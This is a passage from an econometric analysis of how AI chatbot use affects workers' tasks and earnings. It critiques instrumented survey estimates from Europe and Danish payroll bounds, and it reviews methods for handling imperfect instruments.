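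An estimate of zero would exclude an effect of 0.10 only if the standard error fell from 0.164 to about 0.05, which would take roughly ten times as much independent information. Interviewing ten times as many people in the same 35 countries would provide much less than that, because workers in the same country share many conditions.

The cell estimate, unlike the individual gap, also includes spillovers that reach everyone in the cell. For removed tasks, the usual worry is that AI users take over their colleagues' work. If they do, the effect on users' own tasks must be even smaller than the cell estimate suggests, which strengthens the conclusion. The full individual gap could be a real effect only if the spillovers were about −0.12 or lower, meaning that AI use by some workers protects others from losing tasks.

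### A negative estimate that needs explaining

Premise 2 makes the negative estimate for removed tasks even harder to explain. If the bias is upward, the true effect is probably more negative than −0.25, although only 24% of workers in the survey report any removed tasks. A chatbot might sometimes protect a task, for instance by letting an office keep translating its own letters instead of sending them to an outside service, but an effect this large is hard to believe.

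Because upward bias makes the estimate only a ceiling on the effect, a one-sided 95% limit is also reasonable. For removed tasks, this limit is −0.03, slightly below zero. Taken literally, Henseke's argument then implies that AI prevents task removal, not that it has no effect.

Researchers can easily overlook such conflicts between their assumptions. *A Framework for Eliciting, Incorporating, and Disciplining Identification Beliefs in Linear Models* (DiTraglia and García-Jimeno, 2020) shows that beliefs about selection, measurement error and an instrument's validity can each seem reasonable but contradict one another, given the data. It also cites a review of more than 60 papers, almost all of which gave the likely direction of selection, though none used it in their estimates.

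If the remaining bias in the European case is upward and AI does not prevent tasks from being removed, the estimate should be zero or positive in a large sample. If the true value were zero, sampling error would produce an estimate as low as Henseke's −0.251 only about 3% of the time. The estimate may be low by chance, or one of the two assumptions may be wrong.

The belief about bias is the more doubtful of the two, because earlier digitalisation could lower the estimate. Countries with high AI use mostly have highly digital workplaces, and some may have replaced their paper files long ago. A clerk who started work there in 2020 would never have done any filing, while a clerk of the same age in a country that digitalised later may have done filing at first and then stopped. The survey would then record less task removal in the country with more AI.

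Take the earlier two-country example, where the relative rise in professionals' AI use was 20 points, and suppose that using AI raises the chance of losing tasks by 10 points. This adds 2 points to professionals' reports of removed tasks. If earlier digitalisation subtracts 7 points, the instrumented estimate is

(2 − 7) / 20 = −0.25

The true effect is 0.10, but the estimate is about the same as Henseke's. Earlier digitalisation could also lower the estimate for created tasks, because people who have always managed a database may not see that as a new task.

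This explanation is compatible with the result on home working. The recent spread of home working could inflate the estimates while digital changes from a decade earlier deflate them. The net direction of the bias would depend on which effect was stronger, which Henseke's data do not show.

### Misreported AI use

Misreporting affects ordinary and instrumented estimates differently. Suppose 25 of 100 workers use AI, which raises their chance of new tasks by 10 percentage points, but five of the users say they don't. The 80 reported non-users then include five users, so an ordinary comparison gives 9.4 points instead of 10.

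An instrument that raises true AI use by 20 points raises reported use by only 16, because a fifth of users say no. It still raises the share of workers with new tasks by 2 points, so the instrumented estimate is 2/16, or 12.5 points. More generally, DiTraglia and García-Jimeno write reported use as

reported use = constant + (1 + ψ) × true use + noise

Here ψ measures how much errors in the answers depend on true use. It is negative when the errors are mistaken yes-or-no answers. If the instrument is valid and the mistakes are otherwise random, the instrumented estimate is the true effect divided by 1 + ψ. In the example, 1 + ψ is 0.8.

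Such errors move an instrumented estimate away from zero, so they cannot turn a positive effect into Henseke's negative estimate for removed tasks. They can still make premise 2 false. If a fifth of European users had said no, an estimate of −0.251 would correspond to a true effect of about −0.20, which is higher than the estimate.

Ordinary estimates are not a reliable ceiling either, because misreporting shrinks them. If 10% of Danish chatbot users wrongly said they had never used one, about a fifth of the supposed non-users would actually be users, given that 64% of workers reported use. The 2% bound on earnings effects would then rise to about 2.5%.

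### How large an effect on pay should we expect?

The Danish bound is much tighter than the European intervals, but its usefulness depends on how large an effect was plausible. In the 2025 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study, users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours. Marketing professionals and software developers whose employers encouraged chatbot use reported saving about 7%.

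Employers do not usually pass all of a productivity gain on to workers. The table shows how much these time savings would add to pay at different rates of pass-through, assuming each 1% of time saved raises productivity by 1%. The first rate comes from Danish workers' own estimates of how chatbots affected their earnings, and the next two come from a Swedish study that Humlum and Vestergaard cite.

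| Share of the gain passed on to pay | Pay rise from a 2.8% time saving | Pay rise from a 7% time saving |
|---|---|---|
| 3–7% (Danish workers' estimates) | 0.1–0.2% | 0.2–0.5% |
| 10% (gains specific to a firm) | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 26% (gains specific to a worker) | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 2.8% | 7% |

For the average user, the 2% bound rules out pass-through above about 70%, but it doesn't rule out any of the more realistic rates. The Danish result is therefore good evidence that users don't quickly receive the full value of the time they save, but it can't distinguish no pay rise from one worth a more typical share of that value.

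The bounds for single occupations are weaker still. In the 2025 version, they generally excluded only effects above 6%, so even if developers saved 7% of their working time, the study could detect a rise in their earnings only if nearly all of that saving was passed on to them in pay. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledged that the payroll comparisons lacked the statistical power to detect the pass-through rates implied by workers' answers.

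The study would need roughly 15 times as many respondents to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 0.7% pay rise. If the 2% bound is about two standard errors from zero, the standard error is about 1%, and it would have to fall to about a quarter of a percent.

The time savings are also self-reported. If Danish workers overestimate them, as the developers in METR's early 2025 study did, the expected effect on pay would be smaller than the table suggests and even harder to detect.

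### Effects on people who don't use AI

The Danish comparisons also miss any change in pay that reaches users and non-users alike, as in Lang's argument about engineers and computers. Adding more respondents would not fix this. Economists call the unmeasured change the "missing intercept".

AI also affects some workers who don't use it. In the Danish survey, Humlum and Vestergaard found that 4% of people who had never used a chatbot for work reported new workloads because of chatbots. Among teachers who had never used one, the share was 10%, and most of their extra work was monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

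Competition between employers can also distort the workplace comparison. Suppose that workplaces that encourage chatbots and those that don't each employ 10,000 people, and 100 workers move from the second group to the first. The first group now employs about 2% more people than the second, although total employment hasn't changed. If chatbots had also let the first group cut 2% of its jobs, the estimate would be close to zero. The steady rates of hiring and departure in the payroll records make this combination less likely.

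Humlum and Vestergaard reply that effects on non-users have been negligible so far. Part of their evidence is that non-users at workplaces that encouraged chatbots fared about as well as non-users elsewhere. This suggests that colleagues' use did not change non-users' pay much, but a change affecting a whole occupation would not show up in this comparison.

The researchers point out that the 11 exposed occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark. A collapse in these occupations would have reduced that share. But a 3% fall in their pay would lower their share of earnings only from 20% to about 19.5%, and other changes in the economy could easily offset that.

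When asked directly, 99.5% of workers who had never used a chatbot said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. This makes large, visible losses unlikely, but people may not know why a raise was smaller than it would have been.

The most general reply uses an economic model in which AI users affect non-users through the market, for example by producing more and lowering the price of what both groups sell. If neither users' pay nor employment at workplaces that encourage AI use has changed, the model implies that these indirect effects are also close to zero.

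The model treats unchanged pay as evidence of unchanged productivity because it assumes competitive pay, meaning that workers receive the full value of their own productivity gains. But users reported saving time and receiving hardly any of the benefit as pay. If employers or customers keep most of the gain, output can rise and prices can fall while users' earnings stay the same.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect on non-users might be. If 64% of workers each produce 2.8% more, total output rises by about 1.8%. If customers respond to a 1% price cut by buying 1% more, prices must fall by about 1.8% to sell the extra output. Non-users, who produce no more than before, then each bring in about 1.8% less revenue. It is uncertain how much of that loss would reach their pay, but all the checks above could miss an effect of this size. The Danish evidence makes large effects on non-users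 by late 2024 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out small ones.

### Replacing a direction with a range

Formal methods for imperfect instruments require researchers to state how large the remaining bias could be, or at least its direction. *Plausibly Exogenous* (Conley, Hansen and Rossi, 2012) allows the instrument to have a small direct effect on the outcome. In the simplest version, described in *Practical considerations for questionable IVs* (Clarke and Matta, 2018), the researcher chooses the smallest and largest plausible direct effects. The method subtracts each direct effect in that range from the outcome, re-estimates the effect of interest, and combines all the resulting confidence intervals. Researchers can also give more weight to direct effects near zero.

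For Henseke's estimate of created tasks, the results would look roughly like this:

| Assumed bias in the estimate | Range for the true effect |
|---|---|
| None | −0.22 to 0.42 |
| Between 0 and 0.10 | −0.32 to 0.42 |
| Between −0.10 and 0.10 | −0.32 to 0.52 |

Henseke's claim is therefore right when a null with a known upward bias is compared with one that has an equally large bias in an unknown direction. The null with the known bias is more informative because its upper limit does not have to rise. But it is less informative than an unbiased null, because its lower limit has to fall, so the claim is wrong in that comparison.

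Researchers can use data to choose the range. Van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, first estimate the instrument's direct effect among people whose treatment it does not change, then use the result in Conley and colleagues' method. In the European survey, these people could be the workers without computers, whom Henseke left out of the task analysis. If these workers reported more technological change in exposed occupations in high-adoption countries, that would support an upward bias, while less change would support a downward one. The test would be imperfect because a clerk without a computer is unusual and may have experienced digitalisation differently from other clerks. Interviews from before ChatGPT would be better if they had included the same questions.

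Nevo and Rosen (2012), in *Identification With Imperfect Instruments*, assume that the instrument is related to the unmeasured causes of the outcome in the same direction as the treatment is, but less strongly. Suppose that AI use and Henseke's instrument are both positively related to unmeasured causes of job change. Because the instrument is also positively related to AI use, the ordinary and instrumented estimates are both too high, and the true effect must be below the smaller one. For created tasks, the two estimates with both sets of fixed effects are 0.205 and 0.100, so the ceiling is 0.100 before allowing for sampling error. The assumption about direction gives no floor on its own, and neither does Henseke's verbal argument.

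An instrument that reduces AI use could give a lower bound on the true effect. Suppose that chatbot bans are more common at firms that are reorganising jobs. Bans would then be associated with more job change but less AI use, which would bias the instrumented estimate downward. If selection biases the ordinary estimate upward, the true effect must lie between the two estimates. Ban and Kédagni (2021), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects with Imperfect Instruments*, extend this approach to models that do not assume a linear relationship.

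One method that needs no instrument is Emily Oster's. When researchers add controls, it compares how much the estimate moves with how much the controls help explain the outcome. It then calculates how strong selection on unmeasured traits would have to be, relative to selection on measured ones, to reduce the effect to zero. The comparison accounts for a problem DiNardo and Pischke found in research on computers, where an estimate stayed stable because the controls were poor.

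Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett's method calculates how much of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome a confounder would have to explain to account for an entire estimate. Henseke's individual gap for removed tasks is about six times its standard error in a sample of 26,104, so a confounder would have to explain about 4% of each. This figure is probably too low, because the method's formula uses simpler standard errors than Henseke's. In the earlier hypothetical workforce of 1,000, reorganisation explained about 13% of the variation in AI use and 23% of the variation in new tasks that AI use left unexplained, so a confounder of that strength would be more than enough to account for Henseke's gap. For an estimate near zero, researchers can instead calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to hide an effect of a given size.

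Researchers can also apply equivalence tests, like those for pre-trends, to the effect itself. These tests account for sampling error but not for bias. At the usual 5% level, an effect counts as negligible only if its 90% confidence interval lies within limits the researchers chose in advance.

If effects of up to 5 points in either direction count as negligible, neither European estimate shows that the effect is negligible. The 90% intervals extend beyond that range, running from −47 to −3 points for removed tasks and from −17 to 37 points for created tasks. The Danish earnings estimates rule out effects larger than 2%, but they don't rule out an effect of 0.7%.
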